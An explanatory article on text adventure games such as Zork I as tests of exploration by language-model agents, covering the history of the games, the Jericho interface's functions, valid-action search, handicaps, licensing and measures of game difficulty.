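# Text adventure games as tests of exploration by language-model agents, and the Jericho interface

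## Text adventures and the software that runs them

A text adventure, or work of interactive fiction, is a computer game in which the player reads descriptions of a world and types commands to act in it. The program describes a place, the player types something like "open window" or "go north", and the program prints the result. The genre began in the mid-1970s. Its most famous game is Zork, a treasure hunt through the ruins of the Great Underground Empire, which four programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote between 1977 and 1979. Finishing such a game can take hundreds of correct commands, and the player has to work out most of them from the text alone. This attracted AI researchers, first those who train programs by trial and error and more recently those who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

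### The opening of Zork I

Zork's developers later split it into three games for home computers, and the first, Zork I (1980), has become a standard test in AI research. It opens in a field beside a white house. The table shows a short route from there to the cellar, where the underground part of the game starts.

| Command | What the program prints, in brief | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A field west of a white house with a boarded front door; a small mailbox | 0 |
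| open mailbox | There is a leaflet inside | 0 |
| read leaflet | A welcome to Zork | 0 |
| south | The south side of the house, its windows boarded | 0 |
| east | Behind the house; one small window is slightly ajar | 0 |
| open window | It now opens far enough to climb through | 0 |
| enter house | The kitchen, with a sack and a bottle of water | 10 |
| west | The living room: a trophy case, a sword, a brass lantern, a large rug | 10 |
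| take lamp | Taken | 10 |
| move rug | A closed trap door comes to light | 10 |
| open trap door | A rickety staircase leads down into darkness | 10 |
| down | The trap door crashes shut and someone bars it; it is pitch black | 35 |
| turn on lamp | The cellar, with ways out to the north and south | 35 |

Two of these twelve commands earn points. Taking the lamp, moving the rug and opening the trap door earn nothing, though the cellar is out of reach or deadly without them. Records of actual play look much the same. In a run logged in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022), the score reaches 10 when the program goes in through the window. It stays at 10 while the program pushes the rug aside, takes what it can, opens the trap door and then opens the trophy case. *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes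 a longer log. Its first 26 steps (a step is one command and the game's reply) earn 43 points, but 19 of those steps earn nothing. Three events account for 40 of the 43 points: 5 for a jewelled egg in a tree near the house, 10 for the kitchen and 25 for the cellar. The whole game is worth 350 points, most of them for finding its 19 treasures and putting them in the trophy case.

The parser is the part of the game that interprets a typed command or rejects it. Its vocabulary and grammar are limited, and the limits are hard for a player to guess. Zork I rejects "take air pump" as an unrecognised sentence but accepts "take pump" for the same object. It also accepted "break in house" in the 26-step log, and the ten points for the kitchen followed. In *Challenges for Automated Affordance Extraction via External Knowledge Database*, Gelhausen, Fischer and Peters (2023) distinguish parser-based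 games from choice-based games, which offer a list of options at every turn. They add that listing every command the parser accepts turns a parser-based game into a choice-based one. Many AI experiments do something similar, which removes much of the difficulty.

Even a command that the parser accepts may have no effect. Infocom, the company that published Zork, wrote a manual for its game authors in 1989, which circulates as *Learning ZIL* (2002). It advises them to balance special replies against each verb's stock reply, since disk space and development time are too limited to give every input a special reply. A player who gets a stock reply therefore can't tell from it whether the idea was wrong or only the wording.

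The player carries objects in an inventory with a weight limit, so they must choose what to leave behind. The lamp is essential. In a dark place the program prints "You are likely to be eaten by a grue", and a monster called a grue soon kills a player who keeps wandering without a light. The trap door shuts behind the player, so someone who goes down without the lamp cannot go back up for it. A player who dies loses ten points and usually starts again above ground. Maher (2012) explains in *Exploring Zork, Part 1* that the grue was introduced to fix a design problem. In Colossal Cave Adventure, the game that inspired Zork, anyone who walked in the dark fell into a pit. Zork had dark places where a pit made no sense, such as the attic of the house, so Dave Lebling, who co-wrote Zork, borrowed the name of a monster from Jack Vance's fantasy stories.

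Death is obvious when it happens, but many older games also let the player make the game impossible to win without noticing. The classic case in Zork I is the jewelled egg, part of what Maher calls one of the game's cruellest puzzles. The egg contains a clockwork canary, which is also a treasure, and only the thief can open the egg without damage. A player who forces it open ruins the canary, and a player who kills the thief too early can never open it properly. Either mistake puts the full score out of reach, and no message tells the player that the game can no longer be won. Dyer (2011), in *Zork*, a blog post written 310 points into the 616-point mainframe original, describes two similar worries. Throwing a torch at a glacier clears the way but uses up the torch, which is itself a treasure. A cake that Dyer needed had also disappeared, perhaps for good, and Dyer faced a possible restart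 late in the game. An AI player in that position can keep typing sensible commands until the test ends and never finish the game.

### From Colossal Cave to Frotz

Will Crowther, a programmer and caver, wrote Colossal Cave Adventure in 1975 and 1976 and modelled its map on part of Mammoth Cave in Kentucky. Don Woods, a graduate student at Stanford, extended it in 1977 with more treasures and a points system. The game took commands of one or two words. The MIT group that wrote Zork wanted a game that could handle fuller sentences, and Zork accepts lines such as "put the lamp and sword in the case".

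In 1979 members of the group helped to found Infocom. The finished Zork ran on a mainframe and took up about a megabyte. Home computers had a small fraction of that memory, and different makes could not run each other's programs. Two of the founders, Joel Berez and Marc Blank, solved the incompatibility with the Z-machine, a virtual computer that exists only as a specification. Infocom wrote its games in its own language, ZIL (Zork Implementation Language), and translated each one into a file of Z-machine instructions called a story file. For each new make of computer, it then had to write only an interpreter, a program that carries out those instructions on the real hardware. Microsoft (2025) counts Zork among the first truly cross-platform games for this reason. Microsoft, which gained the rights when it bought the publisher Activision, released the source code of all three home-computer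 Zork games under an open licence in November 2025.

Infocom did well in the first half of the 1980s and branched out into mysteries, science fiction and comedy, including *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It also sold InvisiClues, hint booklets printed in invisible ink. The answers ranged from a slight hint to the full solution, so a stuck player could reveal only as much as necessary. Activision bought the company in 1986 and closed it in 1989.

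The Z-machine file format stayed in use after its owner closed. In 1993 Graham Nelson released Inform, a new language and compiler that produces Z-machine story files, and hobbyists have used it to write many free games, including *Anchorhead* and *Afflicted*, which now appear in AI experiments. Playing any Z-machine game, old or new, requires a modern interpreter. A widely used one is Frotz, which Stefan Jokisch wrote in 1995 and David Griffith later took over. Under Griffith, the project separated the code that runs the game from the code that draws the screen, so programmers can put a different front end on the same engine. Jericho, the Python interface used in most research on these games, is such a front end, and it lets an AI program play in place of a human.

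### States, observations and rewards

Researchers usually describe a text adventure as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht et al., 2019), the paper that introduced Jericho, defines this process with five parts. The state *s* is everything the program keeps track of, such as where the player and objects are, whether the lamp is on and whether the troll is alive. The observation *o* is the text the program prints. The action *a* is the typed command. The transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* moves the world from state *s* to state *s*′, and the reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) gives the points earned by taking action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

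At each step, the world is in state *s*ₜ and the agent, the program that chooses the commands, sends *a*ₜ. The game moves to a new state according to *T*, awards *r*ₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which is usually zero, and prints the observation *o*ₜ₊₁. The agent tries to maximize the total reward. It starts without knowing *T* or *R* and never sees *s*, so it must choose each command from the history of texts and commands so far (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, ..., *o*ₜ). In most of the games, the same command in the same state always has the same result. Zork I is an exception because chance decides its fights.

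The definition of the living room in *Learning ZIL* illustrates partial observability. The west exit leads to a passage if the cyclops has fled, and otherwise the program prints that the wooden door is nailed shut. The cyclops is in another room, underground, so an event there changes what "west" does in the living room. The thief is more troublesome because he moves about unseen and takes things the player has put down. An agent that left a key object somewhere twenty steps ago can therefore be wrong about where it is now. Hausknecht and colleagues also point out that rooms need not connect as they would on an ordinary map. A player who goes north and then south may end up somewhere new, which is why human players draw maps as they go.

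Exploration here means choosing an action to find out what it does or where it leads, instead of repeating actions that have already raised the score. Repetition could take an agent far in a game that gave a point for every useful command, but Zork I gives points only at milestones. Between milestones, an agent that learns from points alone has nothing to learn from. Without common sense, it has no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it, as Hausknecht and colleagues put it.

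An agent in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020) had this problem. Trained on the game's own points, it found the kitchen and then the cellar but forgot how to get the egg. It never survived the grue, because picking up the lamp it needed earns no points. When the researchers added a reward for meeting such preconditions, the agent learned to take the lamp and reached a painting in the rooms beyond. A language model starts with an advantage because it already knows something about lamps and locked chests. It still has to learn where things are in the game, and most of its actions will earn no points.

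### Programs that play

A group at the University of York organised the first Text-Based Adventure AI Competition in 2016. The programs used Frotz to play a secret game that the organisers had commissioned or written for the competition. The winner, BYU-Agent from Brigham Young University, scored 18 points out of 100. It learned the value of actions by repeated play and used word statistics from Wikipedia to guess which verbs go with which objects. *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (Kostka, Kwiecień and colleagues, 2017) presented a rival, Golovin, which drew on about 250,000 command patterns from walkthroughs (lists of commands that complete a game), tutorials and the decompiled text of other games. Golovin filled the patterns with nouns from the current description and ranked the results, partly with a model trained on 3,000 fantasy books. Separate routines handled fighting,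 inventory and movement. After several attempts at a game, it replayed its most promising sequence of commands, and the replay counted as its result. On 50 games it did about as well as BYU-Agent, beating it in 12 and losing in 11.

A language model needs none of these special parts, because it already takes in text and puts out text. The simplest way to have one play is for a person to copy text between the game and the model by hand. The basic prompt in *Playing With AI* (2026) tells the model that a person will paste in the game's output after each move, and that it must answer with only a command. It forbids "restart" and gives the model a phrase for conceding when it is completely stuck. A second, longer prompt adds the compass commands, the goal of filling the trophy case, and a warning that going south does not always undo going north. A model given the second prompt has less to discover,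 so its score is not directly comparable with one from the first.

Larger tests replace the person with a harness, the code around the model. The harness puts the game's text into the model's input, picks the command out of the model's answer, passes it to the interpreter and adds the reply to the next input. This repeats until the game ends or the agent reaches a step limit. The model keeps only what the harness feeds back to it between calls, so the designer has to decide whether to include the full history, the last few moves or a set of notes in the input.

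Notes save space, but they can contain mistakes. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) reproduces notes that a language-model agent kept on Zork I. They list 5 points for the egg, 25 for the cellar and a loss of 10 for dying, followed by a sensible list of places still to explore. They also list 10 points for picking up the food and water in the kitchen, but the logs of the other agents show that the game awards those points for entering the kitchen. The agent presumably saw its score go up and inferred the wrong cause, and any plan it based on those notes would include the mistake.

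## How Jericho connects an agent to a game

### Starting a game and sending commands

The simplest way to connect a program to a text adventure is to pass text back and forth through an ordinary interpreter. The Frotz interpreter has a bare interface that suits this, dumb Frotz, which Arch Linux documents as having no sound, graphics, colours or screen handling. A program that plays through dumb Frotz gets only the printed text. Jericho instead runs Frotz inside a Python program that can also read the running game's memory. Most of what Jericho adds depends on this access.

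The part that an agent needs is small. Jericho's *Frotz Environment*, the reference page for the main component, describes an object named `FrotzEnv`, which loads a game file. Its function `reset()` starts the game and returns the opening text. Its function `step()` takes one command and returns the game's reply, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the game, and a small dictionary named `info` with the total score and the number of moves. A session in Zork I begins like this:

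```python
import jericho

env = jericho.FrotzEnv("zork1.z5")
text, info = env.reset()
text, reward, done, info = env.step("open mailbox")

print(text)            # Opening the small mailbox reveals a leaflet.
print(reward, done)    # 0 False
print(info["score"], "out of", env.get_max_score())   # 0 out of 350
```

Hausknecht and colleagues show a longer session in which a trained agent continues around the house to the kitchen, where `step()` returns its first reward, 10.

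Jericho's calls follow the pattern of OpenAI Gym, a common format for environments in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). Researchers can therefore connect a training program written for another game without much rewriting. The end flag is true after either a win or a loss, so researchers have to call `victory()` and `game_over()` to tell which occurred.

### Score, moves and the object tree

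Z-machine games keep running totals in global variables, numbered slots of memory that any part of the game can read and change. In Zork I, slot 0 holds the player's location, slot 1 the score and slot 2 the number of turns, according to a decompiled listing in the IF Archive, an online library of interactive fiction. Jericho reads the score before and after each command and returns the difference as the reward. When the player dies and loses ten points, the reward is −10.

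The total score and the sum of the rewards can differ, because some games do not start at zero. In Jericho's copy of Colossal Cave Adventure, the score starts at 36 out of 350. Hausknecht and colleagues ran four agents on it, and all four finished with 36, so they gained nothing. Their normalised score (the game score divided by the maximum) was still 10 percent. One of the four chose at random from a dozen common commands and averaged 1.8 percent over all the games. About 0.3 percentage points of that average come from the starting score in Colossal Cave Adventure.

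Jericho also gives access to the object tree, the game's internal record of where each object and person is. Rooms, things, characters and the player are all objects in this tree, and each object's parent is whatever contains it. In the opening scene of Zork I, the leaflet's parent is the mailbox, and the mailbox's parent is the spot west of the house. The game stores a container's contents as a chain, in which the first item is the container's child and each later item is the sibling of the one before it. According to Inform's *The object table*, a chapter of the standard that defines the Z-machine, an object's entry takes only nine bytes in the early versions of the format. Four hold 32 on/off flags called attributes, three hold the numbers of the parent, sibling and child, and two hold the address of a list of further values called properties.

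Jericho's *Object Tree* shows the player's entry in Zork I. The player is object 4, named "cretin" internally, with parent 180, sibling 181 and child 0. Object 180 is the field west of the house, and a child of 0 means the player is carrying nothing. When the player walks to another room, the game changes the player's parent. When the player opens a window, the game changes one of the window's attributes but not its place in the tree.

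An agent can ask for the player's location (`get_player_location()`), the inventory (`get_inventory()`) or the whole object tree (`get_world_objects()`). `get_world_state_hash()` condenses the tree into a short code, or hash, which an agent can use to recognise a position it has met before. For example, the hash changes when the player walks from the west side of the house to the north side, and returns to its old value when the player walks back. The thief in Zork I changes the tree by wandering, whatever the player does, so Jericho disconnects him and similar "noisy" objects before it computes the hash.

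### Vocabulary and action templates

A Z-machine game contains its own dictionary. When a player types a line, the interpreter splits it into words and looks each one up there, as Inform's *The dictionary and lexical analysis* describes. Jericho's `get_dictionary()` function returns the whole dictionary. According to Jericho's *Game Dictionary*, each word has labels for whether it is a noun, verb, preposition, direction and so on. Most games compare only the first six or nine letters of a word. Zork I compares six, so "northe" works as well as "northeast".

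The dictionary does not show how words combine, so Jericho also supplies action templates, which are command patterns with up to two blanks, such as "put _ in _" or "take _ from _". The agent picks a template and fills the blanks with words from the dictionary. Zork I's 237 templates and 697 words still allow about 115 million combinations, but that is far fewer than if the agent could combine any four words from the dictionary. Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* gives another reason to use the game's own word list, which is that a handwritten vocabulary may omit a word the game requires, such as "lantern" in Zork I.

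Most combinations of templates and objects are useless, even when the objects exist in the game. Jericho's *Template Action Generator* documents a function that fills every template with a given list of objects. The resulting commands follow the game's grammar, but the function doesn't check whether they do anything. In the documented example, a phone, some keys and a wallet produce "examine wallet", which is reasonable, but also "taste keys" and "put wallet on keys".

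### Saved positions, random seeds and walkthroughs

Jericho can save and restore a game in memory at any moment without using up a move. The function `get_state()` copies everything the interpreter needs in order to continue, including the game's memory, its current place in the instructions and the state of its random number generator. The function `set_state()` restores that copy. In the documentation's example, the agent saves the game, attacks the troll, is beheaded and then restores the saved position. Because this also restores the random number generator, repeating the same attack immediately would end the same way. To get a different result, the agent has to change its command or do something else first.

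Some games involve chance, as in the fights of Zork I. Their random numbers are generated from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed and the same commands always produce the same game. Researchers can set the seed with `seed()`, which takes effect at the next `reset()`. According to the current documentation, if they don't set one, Jericho uses the seed for the game's walkthrough, or a value from the clock if there is no walkthrough. Hausknecht and colleagues (2019) set no seeds and report that the games therefore stayed random throughout. Doing the same with the current default may give the same sequence of random numbers in every run, in which case five runs would show how much the agent's own choices vary, but not how it copes with different luck.

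Jericho also supplies walkthroughs, which an agent's developer can get by calling `get_walkthrough()`. The one for Zork I is for seed 12 and begins by going north twice, climbing the tree and taking the jewelled egg. In *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) note that each game has one walkthrough, which reaches the maximum score but, in games with an element of chance, works only with the default seed. They recorded 1,005 games for each title by replaying its walkthrough under five different seeds, in full or in part and often followed by random moves. Only one of the 1,005 reached the full score.

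A walkthrough is useful for checking that a game file and its seed work, since a correct replay should end with the maximum score. It also shows roughly how long the game is. Because it is a complete solution, the agent must not have access to it during a test.

### Supported and unsupported games

The details above about scores, templates and walkthroughs apply to supported games. Jericho's developers worked these details out one game at a time, and all of the supported games award points. Jericho can also open any other Z-machine game, but it then cannot detect the score, the number of moves or whether a command changed the world. An agent can still enter commands and read the responses, but it gets no reward, and researchers have to work out its progress from the text.

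Hausknecht and colleagues proposed training agents on the much larger collection of unsupported games and keeping the supported games for testing, so that an agent could not memorize the test games. Training without points would need another signal, and they suggested a reward for finding something new.

Sources differ on how many games Jericho supports. Gontier and colleagues describe it as a set of 33 games, while Hausknecht and colleagues sort 56 titles by difficulty. Averages "over the Jericho games" may therefore cover different lists, and the easy games on one list can raise its average considerably.

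### How Jericho finds the valid actions

A valid action is a command that the parser accepts and that changes the state of the game world. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) treats "valid action" as Jericho's name for what other researchers call an admissible action, and describes Jericho as the de facto testbed for research on these games. Working out which commands are valid is a large part of playing, for people as well as programs. Jericho can do this for the agent through `get_valid_actions()`, which tests commands to find the valid ones.

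In the opening scene of Zork I the procedure goes as follows:

1. Jericho saves the current state of the game.
2. It collects the names of things the player could act on. It takes them from the object tree or from the nouns in the text, and here they include the mailbox and the front door.
3. It fills every template with these names. This produces sensible commands such as "open mailbox" and hopeless ones such as "eat door". Some templates have no blanks, and they go in as they are.
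4. It sends a candidate command to the game and checks whether the world has changed.
5. If something has changed, it adds the command to the list. It then restores the saved state and goes on to the next candidate.

The player sees none of this, and the game's state is the same as before. The table gives the results at three points in the session that Hausknecht and colleagues printed, all at the same location west of the house.

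| Situation | Valid actions |
|---|---|
| Start of the game | open mailbox, north, south, west |
| Mailbox open, leaflet inside | take leaflet, close mailbox, north, south, west |
| Leaflet in hand | put down leaflet, put leaflet in mailbox, close mailbox, north, south, west |

"East" is missing from the list because the boarded door blocks the way. "Read leaflet" is missing too, even when the player is holding the leaflet, because reading changes nothing in the game world. "Examine" and most other commands for getting information are left out for the same reason. An agent that may choose only from this list can open, take and move things, but it cannot read a clue. The definition suits a program that learns from points, but it leaves out much of what a human explorer does.

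The wording of the list can also be odd. Behind the house, after the agent has opened the window, one of the valid actions in the printed session is "put down small". This refers to the leaflet, for which the game also accepts the adjective "small". Many commands have the same effect, and Jericho returns only one for each effect, which may not be the most natural wording.

The method is slow because every candidate costs a full turn of the game. If a game has *t*₀ templates without blanks, *t*₁ with one blank and *t*₂ with two, and Jericho finds *n* names, the number of candidates is about

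*t*₀ + *t*₁*n* + *t*₂*n*².

Suppose, for illustration, that 37 of Zork I's 237 templates have no blanks, 100 have one and 100 have two. A room with 5 names would then need 37 + 500 + 2,500 = 3,037 trials, and a room with 10 names would need 11,037. An agent that asks for the list of valid actions at every step repeats this search each time, which Gontier and colleagues note makes the environment much slower. Jericho has an optimised version of the search and can spread the trials over several processes, which reduces the waiting time but not the number of trials.

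The list can also be incomplete, and Microsoft's *Jericho Quick-start* describes it as a "best-guess" list. One cause, according to Hausknecht and colleagues, is that Jericho looks for changes in the object tree, but a game may record an event in a global variable and nowhere else. For example, a guard might let the player pass after hearing a password, and the game might record this only by switching a variable from 0 to 1. Jericho would detect no change and leave the password off the list. Hausknecht and colleagues call such misses rare but possible. Even one can matter, because an agent that relied on the list could not get past the guard.

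In the second step, Jericho fills the blanks with names it finds nearby, so it may also fail to form commands about absent things, such as a question to one character about another who is elsewhere.

A script that Jericho's lead author, Matthew Hausknecht, published on GitHub (mhauskn, 2021) tests for both problems. It plays through a game's walkthrough and gets the list of valid actions from Jericho before each command. If none of those actions has the same effect as the walkthrough's next command, the script prints a warning. It exempts "examine" and the command for waiting, which are not expected to change anything. It also reports any two points in the walkthrough that share a hash, since an agent that relied on hashes would take them for the same position. Researchers can run such a check before giving an agent the list, to find out whether the list is enough to finish the game.

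### The five handicaps

Hausknecht and colleagues call these aids handicaps because they make the game easier. They list five and ask researchers to report which ones an agent used.

| Handicap | What the agent gains |
|---|---|
| Fixed random seed | Chance events repeat exactly, so a series of blows that kills the troll once will kill him every time |
| Loading and saving | Death and wasted objects cost nothing, and the agent can test a command before it commits to it |
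| Templates and vocabulary | The agent knows every verb, sentence pattern and object name in the game, including those for places it has not reached |
| Object tree | The agent knows exactly where it is, what unopened containers hold and where the thief has gone |
| World-change detection, used to list valid actions | The agent knows which exits exist and which commands work, without having to guess |

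Some of these give away the answers to puzzles. In Zork I, a player can scare off the cyclops by saying the name of Ulysses, the hero who blinded a cyclops in Greek legend. A human player has to make that connection. Jericho's data file for the game includes a short list of useful commands, and the excerpt in the documentation begins with "Ulysses". Since this command has no blanks to fill, the valid-action search would try it in every room, and it should appear in the list of valid actions as soon as the agent meets the cyclops. "Move rug" would appear in the same way in the living room, before the agent had any reason to suspect a trap door. The agent would still have to choose the command, but from a short list of actions that all have some effect.

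Saving and loading also lets an agent check its surroundings and inventory without using a turn. At every step, the two learning agents that Hausknecht and colleagues tested received the game's reply, a description of the room and a list of the inventory. To get the last two, Jericho sent "look" and "inventory" to the game and then restored the earlier state. A player who typed the same commands would use two turns, during which the lamp burns down and the thief moves about.

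Scores from agents with different handicaps are not comparable, even on the same game. Hausknecht and colleagues report an average of 32.6 points on Zork I for DRRN, a neural network that they trained on that game, and 10.3 for NAIL, a program with hand-written rules for playing games it has not seen. DRRN chose from the list of valid actions at every step and trained for about 1.6 million steps. NAIL had no handicaps and played the game once, for at most 1,000 steps. The 22-point difference combines the effects of the list, the training and the agents' designs, which cannot be separated using these scores alone.

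There is also no standard discount to apply to scores obtained with the list of valid actions. TDQN, another trained network in the same experiments, used the valid actions only as a guide during training and composed its own commands from templates. It scored 9.9 on *Zork I*, less than a third of DRRN's score, but 16.8 on *Omniquest*, where DRRN scored 5. Hausknecht and colleagues attribute the *Omniquest* result to the game's commands, many of which come from the same template, so TDQN has less to search through than DRRN. The value of the list thus depends on the game as well as the agent, and measuring it requires running the same agent on the same game with and without the list.

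A description of TDQN's test conditions alone would leave out the list of valid actions, which steered the network throughout its training. As Microsoft Research explains, the trained network no longer needs the list when it plays. The step limits also need explaining, because steps were counted differently. For the two trained agents, an episode ended after 100 valid actions and invalid ones did not count, while NAIL's 1,000 steps included its failed commands.

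Jericho is designed to let researchers make the problem harder or easier by choosing which of its optional aids, called handicaps, an agent uses. A method that fails when it must type commands freely may learn something useful when it can choose from a list of valid actions. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the handicaps used.

### Building tests for language models on Jericho

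A language model writes its own commands, so a test doesn't need Jericho's templates or valid actions. The harness needs only `reset()`, `step()` and the score. If the parser rejects a command, the model receives the rejection message, as any player would.

Test builders often add a layer between Jericho and the harness so that they can run these games and others through the same interface. TextWorld, a Microsoft framework best known for generating simple text games, includes such a layer. Its wrapper passes on the game's text and, for supported games only, adds the score, the player's location and whether the player has won or lost. A researcher can also request extra information by name. The wrapper puts "get_" in front of the name and calls the Jericho function with that name, so requesting "walkthrough" returns the full solution and requesting "valid_actions" returns the list of valid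 actions. A test builder may want the walkthrough to measure progress, but adding either request to the settings can make a hard test easy if the harness shows the result to the model.

The harness determines what the model reads. Gontier and colleagues, who trained a language model on recorded games, put the candidate actions, the game's message, the room description and the inventory into each observation. Their games ran to hundreds of steps, and the full record would have been tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they kept only the first and latest observations and replaced the rest with a placeholder. Their model could read its earlier commands but not the game's replies to them. A model that reads the full history plays under quite different conditions, though both games run through the same `step()` function.

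Even a test with free typing and no lists may accidentally keep one handicap, a fixed random seed. If the harness leaves the seed at its current default, every attempt at a supported game with a walkthrough starts from the same seed. This makes little difference over a single attempt, but it matters when the model plays repeatedly and carries notes between attempts, because notes on how the fight with the troll went can then serve as a recipe.

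### Installation, game files and licences

Microsoft wrote Jericho for Linux. Its 2024 instructions list Python 3.9 or later, the language-processing library spaCy and basic tools for compiling programs as requirements. Users need a compiler because PyPI, the public index of Python packages, offers the current version, 3.3.1, only as source code, so each user's computer has to build the Frotz part. Microsoft was also testing Jericho on Macs by the end of 2018, although the 2024 instructions still mention only Linux. Windows users generally need a Linux environment, such as a virtual machine. Published results should include the Jericho version, since defaults such as the seed can change between versions.

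Jericho's code is under the GNU General Public License, version 2, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. That licence does not cover the games, which users download separately. Microsoft's instructions point to a GitHub collection from a group at Brigham Young University, which has the supported games in a separate folder. The collection includes games by hobbyists, who set their own terms, and Infocom's commercial titles. For years researchers, like fans, used the Infocom files without a clear licence, and nobody seems to have stopped them.

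On 20 November 2025, Microsoft licensed the source code of three of the games, Zork I, II and III, under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code as long as they keep the licence notice attached. Microsoft added the licence to copies of the code that Jason Scott, an archivist at the Internet Archive, had put on GitHub in 2019. The licence doesn't cover the packaging, marketing materials or trademarks. Anyone can compile the source into a playable file with ZILF, a modern compiler for Infocom's language.

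The resulting file differs from the one AI researchers have been using. Andrew Plotkin (2025), in *Zork is now open source*, identifies the code for Zork I as release 119, compiled in April 1988, which Infocom apparently never sold. Commercial collections since 1990 have contained release 88, and the session printed by Hausknecht and colleagues opens with the same release number. Plotkin warns that release 119 may not have gone through Infocom's final testing and could contain obscure bugs. Jericho's support for Zork I also depends on where a particular file stores the score and on a walkthrough that works with a particular seed, so a researcher who builds release 119 would have to check both again. Plotkin assumes that Microsoft's licence covers every known version of the three games, including release 88, but admits this is a small liberty because the announcement does not list versions.

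The other Infocom games that Jericho supports, such as *Enchanter*, *Planetfall* and *Trinity*, were not part of the release. Their source code is also on GitHub, without a licence. Plotkin understands that people at Microsoft hope to release the rest but need their lawyers' approval, and the three Zork games took two years. Microsoft may not have the right to release *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Plotkin guesses that Activision returned the rights to Douglas Adams, who wrote the original story, around 1995. The game was missing from Activision's 1996 collection, and Adams put it on his own website soon afterwards.

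## What the games themselves show about their difficulty

Before any agent plays a text adventure, researchers can use the game file to count the commands a player could type, and a walkthrough to find how many steps the solution takes and how many steps separate the points. The games in Jericho are hard by design. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021) describes their difficulties as "originally created to trick and hamper players". By contrast, people often find the solutions to TextWorld's generated games easy or even obvious, according to *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022).

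### Counting the commands

A player who can type any four words from a vocabulary of 700 has 700⁴ possible commands, about 240 billion. Hausknecht and colleagues use this figure to show the size of the problem, but it depends heavily on the assumed command length. In *Modeling Worlds in Text*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021) allow five words from Zork I's vocabulary of 697 and get 1.64 × 10¹⁴ commands, almost 700 times as many.

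Action templates reduce the number of possible actions because each has at most two blanks to fill. A typical game with 200 templates and 700 words has 200 × 700² = 98 million combinations, and Zork I has 237 × 697², or about 115 million. (Microsoft Research gives 98 million for Zork I, which is the figure for the typical game.) Both totals are upper limits because the formula assumes that every template has two blanks.

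Very few of these commands do anything at a given moment. Ammanabrolu and Riedl found fewer valid ones than the hundred or so that Hausknecht and colleagues had suggested there might be. Their program followed the walkthroughs of 36 games, made detours of random moves and recorded Jericho's list of valid actions at each stop. The list averaged 13 actions in *Zork I*, about 6 in *Detective* and 45 in *Enchanter*.

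If 13 of Zork I's 115 million template commands are valid, the share is about one in nine million. The true share is higher, because Jericho lists only one wording for each effect, and *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) notes that many legal commands outside the list still work. But even if a hundred commands worked, an agent that filled in templates at random would need more than a million tries, on average, to hit one. An agent given the list of valid actions still has to find out which of the 13 help it make progress.

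### Solution length and the distance between rewards

Hausknecht and colleagues give the length of each game's walkthrough and the average number of steps between rewards. The table combines some of their figures with counts from *MANGO* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which turned the walkthroughs of 53 Jericho games into maps to test how well language models navigate.

| Game | Steps in the solution | Average steps per reward | Places on the route |
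|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 22 | 22 | 5 |
| *Detective* | 51 | 2 | 32 |
| *Enchanter* | 265 | 15 | 57 |
| *Zork III* | 273 | 39 | 55 |
| *Zork I* | 400 | 9 | 84 |
| *Anchorhead* | 531 | 15 | 118 |
| *Trinity* | 610 | 12 | 94 |
| *Spirit* | 1,264 | 21 | 229 |

*Detective* rewards a player at almost every other step, so a program that learns from points gets frequent feedback. *Zork I* has about 44 rewards spread over its 400 steps. *9:05*, a short game by Adam Cadre, gives its only reward at the end, so a player who fails can't tell from the score which step was the mistake.

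### How far chance can take a player

A simple model shows why the distance between rewards matters so much. Suppose that ten actions are valid at every step, that the next reward requires nine particular actions in order, and that the player chooses at random. The chance of making all nine choices correctly is 1 in 10⁹, or one in a billion. If the number of valid actions is *b* and the distance to the reward is *n* steps, the chance is 1 in *b*ⁿ. Using the measured averages, this gives:

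- *Detective*: 6² = 36
- Zork I: 13⁹, about 10 billion
- *Enchanter*: 45¹⁵, about 6 × 10²⁴
- *9:05*: 14²², about 2 × 10²⁵

*9:05* comes out as hard as *Enchanter* by this measure, although its solution is less than a tenth as long.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats any wrong action as the end of the attempt. In a real game a player who does something useless can usually carry on. The average number of actions needed to complete the nine steps depends on what a wrong action does:

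| Effect of the nine wrong actions at each step | Average number of actions to reach the reward |
|---|---|
| All nine do nothing | 90 |
| One undoes the previous step, eight do nothing | 450 |
| All nine send the player back to the start | 1,111,111,110 |

A game's difficulty for a random player depends on how many mistakes are harmless. Most mistakes above ground in *Zork I* are harmless, since a player can wander round the house for as long as they like. In the dark cellar, moving in most directions can kill the player. Hausknecht and colleagues' random agent scored 113.7 of 360 points on *Detective* and nothing on *Zork I*, where it was also handicapped because none of its stock commands could open the window.

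The model also assumes that the nine actions come one after another, but a player may have to prepare for a reward long before reaching it. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* represents Zork I as a dependency graph of rewards and the things a player must have or do first. The graph is arranged in levels, each depending on earlier ones. A bottleneck is a state that is the only one on its level and has a reward somewhere beyond it, so every player has to pass through it. One example is the spot behind the white house, where the kitchen window is the only way in at that stage. The player can walk about freely before reaching this spot and has many choices after it.

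Some bottlenecks depend on events elsewhere. In Zork I, the player can enter a submerged room only after visiting the reservoir's controls and draining the water, which earns no points. An agent that arrives before the water is drained can try every valid action there and still not get through.

### Obstacles that the counts leave out

Two games with the same solution length can differ greatly in what the player has to work out. Hausknecht and colleagues record which of five obstacles each game contains: darkness, limits on what the player can carry, chance, conversation and words not in an English dictionary. Their table leaves out mazes, clues that matter much later and unwinnable positions, though all three occur in these games.

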